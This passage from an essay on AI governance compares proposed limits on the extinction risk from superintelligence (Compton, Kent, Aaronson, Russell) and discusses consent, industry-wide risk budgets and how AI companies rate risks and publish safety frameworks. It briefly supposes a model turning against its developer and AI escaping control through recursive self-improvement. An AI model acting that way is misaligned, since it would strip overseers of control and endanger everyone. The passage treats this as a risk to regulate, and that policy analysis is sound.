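| Scott Aaronson | 2% in total | 164 million |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million, for one bomb test | about 25,000 |
| Stuart Russell | 1 in 100 million per year | 82 per year |
| Kent, from British radiation policy | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year | 0.000008 per year |

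Kent derived the last limit from British rules for nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing certain risks until they are below one in a million per year. These accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. If society accepts at most a one-in-a-million risk of killing about five people, an equally strict limit on the risk of killing six billion is about 10<sup>−15</sup>. Kent gets 10<sup>−22</sup> by counting the people who could live over the next billion years.

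No developer could show that its risk was that low, because the chance of a mistake in its calculation would be far greater. A government that adopted Kent's limit would effectively ban superintelligence. Kent expected the objection that his limits would halt progress, and replied that more research could almost certainly have greatly lowered the bounds on the risk from the Brookhaven collider. His reply is less convincing for superintelligence, because researchers don't yet have a reliable bound to improve.

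He also conceded that large benefits might justify a risk that isn't negligible. This matters more for AI than for a collider. About 60 million people die each year, so a superintelligence that prevented one death in a thousand would save 60,000 people in its first year, more than the 25,000 expected deaths at Compton's limit. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore reasonably accept that limit. The limit is harder to defend if future generations count. Häggström cites a conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, and a three-in-a-million risk to all of them is an expected loss of 30 billion lives.

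Some people at CERN and Brookhaven considered a different test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent objected that an industry killing 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes. Aaronson's 2% is less vulnerable to this objection, because he hopes that AI would reduce the other dangers.

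Even 2% would be far too high a limit for each new model. Häggström points out that if it applied to every release from every company, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (35, if each carried a risk of exactly 2%). A workable limit would have to cover the whole industry over a fixed period, and regulators would have to divide it among the companies.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone

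Compton never publicly corrected Buck's article, as far as Kent knew, so Kent inferred that he really had named three in a million as the highest acceptable risk to everyone on Earth. That silence is weak evidence, and Bethe publicly insisted that Buck had misunderstood. But when Kent asked Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

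Kent's main objection to the collider reviews was similarly that the managers of a laboratory had chosen which scientists to consult, and those scientists had applied their own standards of acceptable risk. Expertise in nuclear physics, or in AI, doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much danger other people should accept. Kent wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment. With AI there is another reason to agree on limits early, because a company that has already spent billions on a model will be tempted to find its risk acceptable.

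Consent is hard to obtain when a technology puts everyone on Earth at risk. Patients can refuse a medical treatment, but if every person could veto a technology, hardly any large project would go ahead. Any weaker rule would expose some people to a risk they had refused. Häggström therefore gives up on individual consent and asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even a perfectly informed American election would exclude the people of other countries, who make up about 96% of the world's population and would share the risk.

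### What developers publish instead

No AI company seems to have published a Compton constant by late 2026. Adam Coleman wrote in July that none had, in his personal newsletter *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (2026). A personal newsletter is weak evidence, but his claim is consistent with the Institute's findings from the same month. Its reviewers complained that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked any numerical thresholds.

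Russell said the companies' leaders admit that the risk could be "one in ten, one in five, even one in three", but can't justify those figures. The figures are personal estimates that a regulator can't check, and they are above every limit in the table.

Official documents mostly rate risks in words. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tested models for dangerous abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. It rated each area as low, medium, high or critical, and the highest rating became the model's overall rating. These ratings describe what a model could do, not the probability that it would turn against its developer or that the safeguards would fail.

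Anthropic has likewise used verbal ratings in its risk assessments. Such ratings are more honest than a percentage nobody can justify, but a "very low" risk could mean 1% or one in a million. Only one in a million would satisfy Compton's limit. The Institute has asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include a probability, but it can also rely on several separate arguments, as the physicists' case for the Large Hadron Collider did. Separate arguments may suit AI better than a single percentage, because reviewers can challenge each one. Reviewers would still need to know how safe the system has to be.

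The Institute does not appear to grade companies on whether they meet Tegmark's demand, although he is its president. None of the 37 indicator titles in its Summer 2026 Index mentions a probability of losing control, though the Institute does recommend measurable thresholds tied to levels of risk. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, the category closest to the Compton constant. The Institute could easily press for the number by adding an indicator that covers it, though some companies would probably ignore the question. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey.

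Tegmark has also asked for rules that don't depend on a calculation. In his July 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, he called for safety standards and a ban on recursive self-improvement, and did not mention the Compton constant. More than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies had just asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" AI development. Governments could adopt Tegmark's ban without agreeing on any probability, but they would have to decide how much AI may contribute to developing a new model before that counts as self-improvement.
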